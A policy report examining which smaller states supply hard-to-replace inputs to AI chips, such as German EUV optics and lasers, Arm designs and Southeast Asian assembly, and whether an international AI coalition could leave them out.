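# Smaller Semiconductor Chokepoint States and Whether an AI Coalition Can Leave Them Out

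## How AI chips are made and what leaving a state out means

Companies train and run advanced AI models on AI accelerators, chips built for that work. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). No country makes these chips alone. The leading six states, which have the broadest roles in producing them, are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and China. Other states supply something narrower that buyers would struggle to get elsewhere, such as the German optics inside the machines that print the finest chip patterns, or the processor designs that the British company Arm licenses. A second-tier state is one outside the leading six that supplies at least one narrow, hard-to-replace input to advanced chips. The term refers to the breadth of a state's role, not its importance, since every advanced chip may depend on a part that a second-tier state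 supplies.

An AI coalition is a group of governments that act jointly on advanced AI. It can act through chip production, which has many chokepoints. These are steps or inputs with so few suppliers that interrupting one stops or badly slows everyone who depends on it. Small coalitions are easier to run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that its proposed treaty stays flexible if few parties have to consent to changes. But a government outside a small coalition may control a step or input that the members need.

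### What an AI coalition is for

A coalition may want to secure its members' supply of chips. In 2021, a fire in Japan, a drought in Taiwan, a storm in Texas and unexpected shifts in demand caused a worldwide chip shortage, according to Hillrichs and Wölfl's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2025). The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* proposes the mild remedies of adding suppliers and having governments share information about markets and policies. The US-led Pax Silica grouping also works on supply.

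A coalition may instead want to deny chips to outsiders. Governments do this with export controls, which legally require exporters to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The government can refuse a licence because of the product, the buyer or the likely use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on the existing controls of the United States and its allies. Members would withhold the most advanced AI chips from any state until it had put certified AI safeguards in place. Belfield argues that stockpiling would not help an excluded state for long, because each generation of chips falls behind within years or even months.

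The third purpose is to monitor or limit AI computing everywhere, members included. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and inspected facility. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to that facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes similar tracking, from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation.

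These purposes call for different members and different commitments from suppliers. China is a founding member of the council that governs Scher and colleagues' treaty, but it is the main target of the American controls that Belfield starts from. A coalition needs a supplier to keep shipping for secure supply, needs the same supplier to refuse certain customers for denial, and may need records or inspectors at the supplier's plants for monitoring.

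### One accelerator, from design to server

AI accelerators are usually designed by American companies. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, or cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own use, lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which simulates and checks the circuit before manufacturing. They also license finished blocks of the design from other firms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) ranks Arm as the most important commercial licensor of processor cores, the parts that carry out a program's instructions.

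A specialist then turns the layout into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Japanese suppliers lead in both photomasks and wafers, the discs of very pure silicon on which a fabrication plant (fab) builds the chips.

The fab works in layers and goes through much the same cycle for each:

- A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer.
- A machine called a track coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
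- A lithography scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist.
- Etching and cleaning tools remove the material that the pattern leaves exposed.

At some stages other machines also alter the electrical properties of the silicon. For the finest layers the scanner uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners. American and Japanese firms make most of the other tools. Production can take more than a thousand steps, according to OECD figures that Marciniak cites, and a fab that lacks one essential class of machine gains little from having the rest. ASML and the track makers are therefore complementary suppliers, meaning that they make different things and a fab needs both. Rival suppliers make the same product and can replace each other.

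Taiwan's TSMC fabricates most accelerator processors, around 90 percent according to Scher and colleagues. They wrote in 2025 that most AI chips came from one family of manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants could run. Even by a generous count, an inspectorate would have to watch fewer than 20 fabs, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

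Meanwhile memory makers, chiefly SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with Micron in the United States, produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This is ordinary working memory stacked several dies high, so that it can sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough. (A die is a single bare chip, cut from a wafer.)

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, connects them through a layer of very dense wiring, and the assembly then sits on a substrate, often from the Japanese firms Ibiden or Shinko. A fault at this stage can waste several expensive dies. Most other chips need only conventional assembly and test, in which a plant cuts the wafer, encloses and connects each die, and checks that it works. China has the largest share of that business, 30 percent according to Evertiq (2025), an electronics trade publication.

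Finally, contract manufacturers, led by Taiwan's Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and Wistron, mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers. Much of this work takes place outside Taiwan, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) mentions plants near the data centres, for example in Mexico.

The table shows the leading state at each step. Most of its figures come from Akimitsu's measurements of concentration along the supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, whose data date from around 2021.

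| Step | Leading state | How concentrated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | United States | one firm supplies about 86% | Akimitsu |
| Design software | United States | 96% | Lin |
| Licensed core designs | United States | 52%, with 43% for the UK's Arm | Lin |
| Advanced photomasks | Japan | 53%, with 40% for the United States | Lin |
| Silicon wafers | Japan | five firms, from several countries, hold 90% | Akimitsu |
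| EUV lithography | Netherlands | 100%, all ASML | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | three firms hold all of it, the largest about 57% | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | 90%, all TSMC | Akimitsu |
| Conventional assembly and test | China | 30% | Evertiq |
| Server assembly | Taiwan | four large contract manufacturers | Marciniak |

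Some of these figures rest on older data. Akimitsu's 92 percent for Taiwan comes from 2021 research, though Scher and colleagues' figure for TSMC is close to it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, a later version of the data that Lin used, shows Chinese toolmakers gaining share in etching, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, though lithography remained China's main constraint.

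### Why these six, and who else could be on the list

The usual reasons for naming each of the six are short:

- The United States designs most accelerators and sells most of the design software, along with much of the fabrication equipment.
- Taiwan fabricates and packages most of the advanced processors.
- South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung also runs advanced logic fabs there.
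- Japan supplies wafers, photoresist, masks, substrates and many of the tools.
- The Netherlands has ASML.
- China has large capacity in older kinds of chip and in assembly and test, is building its own accelerators, and produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need.

The list is a convention based on market position, and other authors choose different states. Belfield names five states and leaves out China, because his agreement starts from the controls of the United States and its partners. The OECD also lists five, but includes China and omits the Netherlands because it counted wafer fabrication capacity, nearly 90 percent of which is in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. Evertiq lists six, with the European Union in place of the Netherlands. Lin, who selected the United States and its key partners, adds Germany and the UK.

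Hillrichs and Wölfl, economists at the ifo Institute in Munich, applied an explicit rule. They took 72 semiconductor-related product categories from world trade data and kept every country that ranked among the top three exporters of a product making up at least 1 percent of that trade. Nine countries qualified: the leading six, Germany, Singapore and Malaysia. The two economists acknowledge that the rule has limits. Trade data do not separate GPUs from other processors, so a country can rank high on chips that have nothing to do with AI. The data also barely record design services, so the economists left those out, and countries that are strong mainly in design, such as the UK or Israel, had little chance of appearing.

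Even a company's nationality is debatable. Lin credits Arm's 43 percent to the UK while noting that Arm has a Japanese owner. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that it assigns country shares by where a firm's ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where production takes place. Applied strictly, that rule would credit Arm's share to Japan and leave Britain with almost nothing, although a British government could still pass laws that bind Arm because it is based in Cambridge.

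The choice of list matters because Belfield uses his to argue that the agreement needs the active participation of only a small group. Many steps in the chain have only one company each, and those companies sit in five friendly countries. His argument holds for the firms that sell the finished machine or chip, but it leaves the question open for their suppliers. Marciniak points out that ASML depends on specialised optical, laser, mechanical and electronic suppliers. Hillrichs and Wölfl found that the Netherlands runs a deficit with Germany in semiconductor-related trade, which they read as reflecting the supply chain behind Dutch equipment.

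Germany is a second-tier state because it supplies optics and lasers for EUV machines, and the UK is one because of Arm's designs. Malaysia and Singapore package and test chips, and Singapore also held 98 percent of the market for one class of assembly tool in Lin's data. Israel has chip design teams and makers of inspection equipment. In smaller niches, Lin gives Austria's EV Group 83 percent of the market for tools that align and bond wafers, and Sweden's Mycronic 97 percent of the market for laser tools that draw circuit patterns without a mask. A high share alone does not make an input hard to replace, since buyers may find a substitute or another firm may learn to make it.

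### Three ways to leave a state out

A state can be outside a coalition in three senses. It may have no vote on the rules. It may have no duty to apply them, so its companies can, under its own law, keep selling to anyone. Or it may have no share in the benefits, such as guaranteed supply, access to advanced chips, or permission to buy chipmaking equipment.

Israel applies the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists without being a member. The Arrangement is a group of states, 42 of them when India joined in 2017, that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists have no legal force, and each member applies them through its national policies, according to RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore. Israel requires authorisation to export anything on the lists, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's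 *Israel Export Control Information*, and Israel's Defense Export Control Agency confirms that the country's defence export law relies on them. Israeli exporters therefore follow rules their government had no vote on. Their duty to do so comes from Israeli law, which Israel could repeal without breaking any promise to Wassenaar's members.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would put even some of the leading six in a mixed position. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. If the Netherlands joined the treaty, it would have to apply the rules and could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval. But every sale of AI chip-making equipment, even to another party, would need the council's consensus, so ASML's exports would depend on two foreign governments. The draft leaves room on the council for states with "specific leverage over AI development". Scher and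 colleagues would ask Taiwan to declare itself bound and accept inspections without becoming a party. Because the treaty presumes denial of AI chips to non-party states, Taiwan would also need a special provision to share in the benefits.

Companies may also follow the rules even if their government has no duty to apply them. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and a chip supplier in a second-tier state may well depend on all three.

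## What makes an input hard to replace

A state can sometimes put pressure on others because a network they all use runs through its territory. In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the standard account of how this works, Farrell and Newman observe that networks of trade, finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers join where most others already are. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or refuse someone access (the "chokepoint effect"). An AI coalition would rely on the panopticon effect to monitor computing and on the chokepoint effect to deny chips to outsiders.

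Authority over a hub is of little use to a government that lacks suitable laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. The European Union has jurisdiction over SWIFT, but its financial regulation is fragmented, and it controlled SWIFT only when all member states agreed on sanctions. The United States has laws that reach foreign banks and a Treasury office that enforces sanctions. After it left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened SWIFT with penalties, and SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions despite EU opposition.

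Farrell and Newman expect only the United States and a few others to gain much from controlling hubs, but they add that other states "may still be able to play a disruptive role". They also point out that some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any single point of control. Whether a small state could disrupt chip production depends on whether its product is more like SWIFT or more like oil. Six tests help to decide:

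- **Market share:** how much of the world's supply comes from the state's firms.
- **Rivals' ability to expand:** whether firms elsewhere already make the product and could make much more of it.
- **Replacement time:** how long buyers would need to obtain an equivalent from somewhere else.
- **Stocks and copies:** how long buyers could carry on with what they already hold.
- **Government control:** whether the state's government can actually stop the flow.
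- **Cost to the government:** what the state itself would lose by stopping it.

### Market share and the concentration index

Economists usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Competition authorities now use the index to judge mergers, but the economist Albert Hirschman devised it to measure the power of nations (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, 2026). Hirschman was studying how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours.

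Akimitsu gives Herfindahl-Hirschman index values for July 2026 of 2,030 for chip design software, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging. These are equivalent to markets split evenly among about 4.9, 2.4 and 1.2 firms. All three values exceed 1,800, the level above which American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated.

The memory figure fits shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent for the three makers, since 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Two of the three are South Korean, so counting by country instead of firm raises the index to roughly 6,600. The country count is more useful for a coalition of governments, because one government's order can bind all the firms under it.

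The packaging figure, 8,100, is TSMC's 90 percent share squared. Akimitsu adds nothing for small suppliers that the sources lump together, so each value is a lower bound. If a single rival held the remaining 10 percent, the index would rise only to 8,200, even though that rival's existence would matter a great deal to a customer that TSMC had cut off.

The result also depends on how one defines the market. Hillrichs and Wölfl computed the index for exports of semiconductor-related goods and found that photographic plates were the most concentrated, with a score equivalent to 4,000. EUV scanners would score 10,000 if counted separately, but trade statistics combine different versions of the same kind of equipment.

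### Why a high share can mislead

Many of this report's market-share figures for narrower inputs come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a free online map of the tools, materials and processes behind advanced logic chips. Users can highlight the inputs a given country supplies, or those that few countries supply. The darkest shade marks inputs for which one country's firms hold more than 75 percent of the market.

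Japan's large share of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around a fab, is a poor guide to what would happen if Japan stopped selling them. Its share was 88 percent in the version of the Explorer that Lin used, which is enough for the darkest shade and for a country-level concentration index of at least 7,744, close to the score of advanced packaging. But the Explorer describes wafer handlers as relatively uncomplicated, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them. Lin suggests that these countries could scale up production if necessary.

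On 14 July 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory released the Explorer update that Lin expected. It replaced 2019 data with 2024 data for most inputs and added shares for individual companies, but some inputs still use figures from 2019 or 2022. The shares Lin gives for second-tier states, such as Singapore's share of integrated assembly tools, come from the older version. Neither version gives factory capacity, so the Explorer can help with the market-share test but is of little use for judging whether rivals could expand.

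### When suppliers are rivals

A buyer who loses one supplier can turn to a rival at some extra cost. The cost depends on how similar the suppliers' versions of the product are, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When one version becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, buyers purchase about σ percent less of it relative to the other. A high σ means the versions are close substitutes.

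In the usual model, the buyer's cost per unit, P, satisfies

P<sup>1−σ</sup> = a<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub><sup>1−σ</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub><sup>1−σ</sup> + …

where p<sub>1</sub> is the first supplier's price and a<sub>1</sub> reflects how well its version suits the buyer. Each supplier's term, as a fraction of the total, equals its share of the buyer's spending. If suppliers with a combined share s disappear, only a fraction 1 − s of the total remains. For any σ above 1, the buyer's cost then rises by the factor

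(1 − s)<sup>−1/(σ−1)</sup>

| Share cut off | σ = 6 | σ = 3 | σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 10 | 370 |

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) derive this same factor in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* for a country that loses the foreign inputs a dominant power controls. They use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. Both values are for broad sectors, not particular chip inputs, though an appendix repeats the calculation with separate values for narrower sectors. The column for σ = 3 is an illustration.

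The last small supplier matters most. With σ = 3, raising control from 90 to 99 percent triples the factor, while the concentration index for a single dominant firm rises by only about a fifth, from 8,100 to 9,801. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of a dominant power's coercion if an alternative supplier has even 10 percent of the market. They also argue that the United States and its allies, who already provide most of the world's financial services, would gain considerable power if Singapore joined them.

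Immersion scanners, the most precise lithography machines after EUV, are a similar case. They print through a layer of water. In Lin's data, ASML sold 91 percent of them and Japan's Nikon sold the other 9 percent. With σ = 3, Dutch controls alone would multiply a buyer's cost by 3.3. If Japan also refused to sell, the buyer would have no supplier, and both governments do control exports of some of these machines. Wafer bonding tools show the same effect among second-tier states. Losing Austria's EV Group, with 83 percent of sales, would multiply the cost by 2.4. Losing Germany's SUSS MicroTec as well, with only 13 percent, would raise the factor to 5.

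The formula can understate the harm because it holds the remaining suppliers' prices constant. That is reasonable for a small economy, and Clayton and colleagues treat each target as one, but China's demand for chipmaking inputs is large. A remaining supplier's old market share is a poor guide to how much the excluded buyers can get from it unless it can expand. If those buyers used to take 30 percent of world output and the one remaining supplier makes 5 percent, it would have to grow to six times its size to serve them, even if it dropped every other customer.

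It can also overstate the harm, because it leaves out the buyer's own industry. Clayton and colleagues' full measure accounts for buyers switching to domestic suppliers. If a country's own firms receive half the spending on an input, losing 95 percent of foreign supply would raise the input's overall cost by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.8 for the foreign part alone. This calculation uses their σ of 6 for goods and their value of 3 for switching between domestic and foreign suppliers.

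### When every part is necessary

A lithography machine without lenses prints nothing, however many lasers it has. With complementary parts, output follows whichever part is scarcest:

output = the smallest of x<sub>1</sub>/b<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>/b<sub>2</sub>, …

where x<sub>1</sub> is the available quantity of the first part and b<sub>1</sub> is how many of them each machine needs. If the supply of the scarcest part falls by 30 percent, output falls by 30 percent. If it falls to zero, so does output.

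The price of a part hardly matters to whether a manufacturer can do without it. Akimitsu shows that a small rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a lens accounts for 2 percent of a machine's cost, doubling its price raises the machine's cost by 2 percent. But if nobody will sell the lens, the manufacturer cannot build the machine at all. Similarly, gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, but a manufacturer whose design needs it cannot make the chip without it.

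Clayton and colleagues' model approaches this case as σ falls toward 1. The exponent in the formula then grows without limit, and a supplier with a tiny share of the market can do as much damage as one that controls all of it. Akimitsu cites a study of real firms by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, which found that when natural disasters struck suppliers, their customers suffered large losses. The losses were concentrated among customers who bought specialised inputs that were hard to substitute.

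A supply chain usually combines both cases. Lithography and packaging are complementary, since every accelerator needs both, but within packaging several firms may compete. This leads to different membership rules for different coalitions:

- To secure its own supply, a coalition needs access to every essential input, but one adequate maker of each is enough.
- To deny chips to outsiders, it needs to control only one essential input, but it has to include every significant maker of that input.

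A coalition that includes the Netherlands does not need Germany's help to block sales of EUV machines, but it does need German parts to keep building them. An assembly plant in Malaysia may be easy for coalition members to replace but still valuable to an excluded buyer with no alternative.

The table gives the case that best fits each second-tier state. Its entries for Austria, Sweden and Singapore's tools rely on Lin's older shares.

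| State | Input | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Optics and lasers for EUV machines | Complementary: the machine cannot work without them |
| United Kingdom | Arm's processor designs | Rival for a new chip, because other firms license designs; complementary for a chip already built around Arm's |
| Malaysia | Assembly and test | Rival: plants in other countries do the same work |
| Singapore | Assembly and test | Rival, as in Malaysia |
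| Singapore | Integrated assembly tools | Complementary, with hardly any rival makers |
| Israel | Chip design teams | Complementary for the chips they are working on |
| Israel | Inspection equipment | Rival: firms elsewhere make it too |
| Austria | Wafer bonding tools | Rival, with one small competitor in Germany |
| Sweden | Laser tools that draw patterns without a mask | Partly rival: Japanese electron-beam tools can do some of the same work |

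### Replacement time, stocks and copies

An input can become easier to replace over time. In the first weeks after a stoppage, almost any part is complementary, because the buyer has designed and tested the product around it. Given a few years, engineers may adapt the product or another firm may learn to make the part. For this reason, Clayton and colleagues limit their estimates to the medium run. They assume firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, and they leave the question of how long it takes to build new capacity to later research.

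Switching can be slow even where a rival already exists. Hillrichs and Wölfl cite the analyst Jan-Peter Kleinhans, who argues that chip designers rarely change foundries (the companies that fabricate chips for others) because it takes months before the new plant's chips pass their tests and enough of them work. A newcomer takes longer still because it has to learn the process. Meanwhile, the established supplier, with its years of practice, can cut prices until the newcomer gives up. Akimitsu writes that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all abandoned gallium production when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

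Gallium also shows that a near-monopoly may be replaceable. China produces nearly all of the primary metal, but aluminium refineries everywhere process ore that contains it. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost no gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current production. The plants would need recovery equipment but no new mines. Manufacturers can't add EUV optics production to existing plants this way.

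What matters to a buyer is whether its stocks last until the replacement arrives. A firm with six months of stock and a three-year wait faces a gap of two and a half years. The type of input makes a large difference here:

- Chemicals and metals run out as the fab uses them, so the buyer is safe only for as long as its stockpile lasts.
- Machines keep working after sales stop, provided that the owner can still get spare parts and service. A stoppage mainly prevents expansion.
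- Designs and software do not run out at all. A company that already has a copy can go on using it, and the supplier's remedy is a lawsuit or the refusal of newer versions.

Lin argues that design inputs are easier to transfer and use than physical equipment and may be harder to control in the long run. So a high share of processor designs gives less control over existing products than an equal share of a chemical that fabs use up every day.

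### Whether a government could and would stop the flow

Factories, patents and headquarters can be in different countries, and each government may have power over only one of them. The state that appears in market-share statistics may be unable to halt production, while another state can. Even a government with clear jurisdiction needs a law that covers the product and officials who can enforce it. The United States, for example, hosts most of the large internet companies. It used that position for surveillance but, in Farrell and Newman's account, had no suitable legal means of making those companies cut off other countries.

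An outside power can also approach the supplier directly. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points out that companies give less weight to the wider consequences of conceding than their government does. The government may then find that the firm has already agreed to the outside power's terms.

Stopping exports is costly for the state that does it. Hillrichs and Wölfl found that semiconductor-related goods make up 57 percent of Taiwan's exports, 30 percent of Singapore's and 26 percent of Malaysia's. These figures include all kinds of chips and equipment, so a ban on one AI-related input would affect only part of the trade. But customers could retaliate against the rest, and many suppliers also import from the countries they sell to. A firm that makes a part for a single customer also couldn't sell that part to anyone else.

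Restricting an input leads buyers to look for alternatives over the longer term. Chinese firms increased their research and development in response to American semiconductor controls, according to Clayton and colleagues. A large power can absorb some of this because it controls many inputs and can threaten to withhold several at once. A second-tier state with one narrow product has little else to threaten with, and if its customers learn to replace that product, it loses both the trade and the leverage.

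## German optics and lasers for EUV machines

Two German companies make parts that every EUV machine needs. Carl Zeiss SMT, the chip equipment arm of the optics group Zeiss, makes the mirrors that steer the light. Trumpf, an industrial laser maker near Stuttgart, makes the laser that produces the light. ASML, which assembles the machines, had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report. ASML buys its optics only from Zeiss, and TRUMPF (2025) calls its partnership with ASML exclusive.

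### How the machine makes and steers its light

Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, even air, as Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* explains, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Glass would absorb it too. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus their light with lenses, but its EUV machines use mirrors, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. A pattern reaches the wafer in six steps:

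1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, 50,000 of them a second.
2. Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet, first with a weak pulse that flattens it and then with a strong one that turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons.
3. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and a bowl-shaped mirror, the collector, gathers it.
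4. The illuminator, a further set of mirrors, shapes the light into an even beam and directs it at the photomask.
5. The mask, which in an EUV machine is also a mirror, reflects the light except where its pattern absorbs it.
6. The projection mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer.

Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, builds the light source around Trumpf's laser. Zeiss makes the collector, the illuminator and the projection mirrors.

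An EUV mirror is a stack of alternating molybdenum and silicon films, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between films reflects a little light, and the spacing makes these reflections reinforce one another. Even so, a good mirror reflects only about 70 percent. If each surface reflects a fraction R of the light, then after n surfaces the fraction left is

R<sup>n</sup>

The light in one machine typically reflects off about ten surfaces, counting the mirrors and the mask. If each surface reflects 70 percent of the light, less than 3 percent reaches the wafer (0.7<sup>10</sup> = 0.028). Because the losses multiply, small differences in the quality of the coatings have a large effect. A rival whose mirrors reflected 65 percent would get only 1.3 percent of the light to the wafer, and would need more than twice as much light to expose wafers at the same speed.

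The mirrors also determine how fine a pattern the machine can print. By a formula called the Rayleigh criterion,

smallest feature = k<sub>1</sub> × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k<sub>1</sub> depends on the rest of the process. With k<sub>1</sub> at 0.3, an immersion DUV machine (193 nanometres, NA 1.35) can print features of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine (NA 0.33) gets down to about 12, and ASML's newest type, High-NA EUV (NA 0.55), to about 7.

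A higher numerical aperture requires bigger mirrors. The projection optics of a High-NA machine have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. Single mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms, and Zeiss spends months on each one. To check them, it had to build a vacuum chamber that measures 5 metres by 10 and weighs more than 150 tons. A newcomer would have to build its own measuring equipment before it could tell whether its mirrors were good enough.

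### How ASML and Zeiss depend on each other

Every ASML lithography machine since the late 1980s has had Zeiss optics. ASML tells investors that Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators, collectors and other critical optics, and that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML says that if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce for a long period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

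That warning covers DUV machines as well as EUV. ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, and all of them needed Zeiss optics. The only machines chipmakers could buy elsewhere were some DUV models from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. For many parts ASML follows what it calls "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that a second firm could make the part if the first one failed, but its warning about Zeiss suggests that no second firm could make the optics.

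Zeiss SMT depends on ASML nearly as much as ASML depends on it. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from Zeiss SMT and its subsidiaries in 2025, up from €3.33 billion two years earlier. Zeiss SMT's revenue was €5.06 billion in its financial year to 30 September 2025. ASML therefore seems to account for close to nine-tenths of Zeiss SMT's sales, though the ratio is approximate because the two periods differ by three months. The same purchases equal about 29 percent of ASML's cost of sales.

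Zeiss could not easily find another buyer, because Nikon and Canon do not make EUV machines and the arrangement with ASML is exclusive. ASML has also financed much of Zeiss's growth. At the end of 2025, Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans, and ASML had paid a further €1.19 billion in advance for optics. The loans for new plant are interest-free, and their repayments rise and fall with Zeiss SMT's revenue, so a stoppage would presumably delay them too.

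ASML has owned 24.9 percent of Zeiss SMT since 2017. Carl Zeiss AG owns the rest, and is itself wholly owned by the Carl Zeiss Foundation (ZEISS, *Extremely precise, extremely successful*, 2025). So a coalition government could not gain control of the optics by having a friendly investor buy the shares on a stock exchange.

### Why Zeiss sets the pace for new machines

Only two places in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany, can build the optical columns for ASML's machines. Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of space for production and related work at Oberkochen. It broke ground in 2022, and staff began moving into the first finished building in July 2026. Zeiss is also building a new factory at Wetzlar.

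ASML plans to make roughly 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and about 30 percent more, or about 85, in 2027. It is considering another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring output to about 110. ASML is also cutting assembly time per machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. But Tom's Hardware points out that more floor space does not reduce the months Zeiss needs to shape and check a mirror.

A coalition trying to secure more AI chips would therefore want Zeiss to expand, which would require German planning permission, workers and electricity whether or not Germany had a vote. A coalition trying to limit AI computing would benefit from Zeiss's small output, because inspectors could count the optics sets leaving two sites.

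Trumpf has also redesigned its EUV laser. The new version has more than 450,000 parts, weighs over 20 tons, and is meant to give ASML's next machines more power while using less energy. Trumpf first tested it successfully in 2025 and planned to start series production in 2026. A would-be rival therefore has to match a product that is still improving, though an older laser would be enough to keep existing types of machine in production.

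### How long replacement would take

China has tried to build its own EUV machines without help from ASML, Zeiss or Trumpf, and its progress is the best available evidence of how long replacement would take. Potkin reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Reuters, December 2025) that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

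Two of those people told Reuters that the prototype lagged mainly because researchers had struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a Chinese state laboratory, had made the prototype operational by finding a way to feed EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work. The builders had salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. ASML says no customer in China has ever bought an EUV machine.

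Several pieces of news have followed:

- In July 2026, Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines. The Information, a technology news outlet, gave planned output as about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.
- In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relayed a Financial Times report that China's leading home-grown DUV machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but Chinese buyers can find such lenses second-hand. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, is funding a replacement.
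- In October, the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company claims that 90 percent of it is Chinese-made, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, and mass production is still three to five years away.

The September report is the most telling about optics because it shows that a machine intended to free China from foreign suppliers still had German lenses from Zeiss, even though DUV lenses are a much older technology than EUV mirrors. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, which co-developed that machine, so it is quite possible that Aishengna's production machines also rely on salvaged lenses. If they do, the supply of old ASML equipment will limit how many the company can make.

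The new light source matters less than its publicity suggests. After ten reflections at 70 percent each, a 15-watt source would deliver less than one watt to the wafer. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source's performance falls far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are futile. Ahn also told The Star (*China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026) that optics remain one of the biggest hurdles and that even Nikon and Canon never mastered EUV.

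But sceptics have been wrong before. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, when the Shenzhen prototype was already running. China also knows that the method works and employs people who have built such machines, advantages ASML lacked when it started. The table compares China's targets with the Western firms' experience.

| What happened or is planned | Years | Time taken | Source |
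|---|---|---|---|
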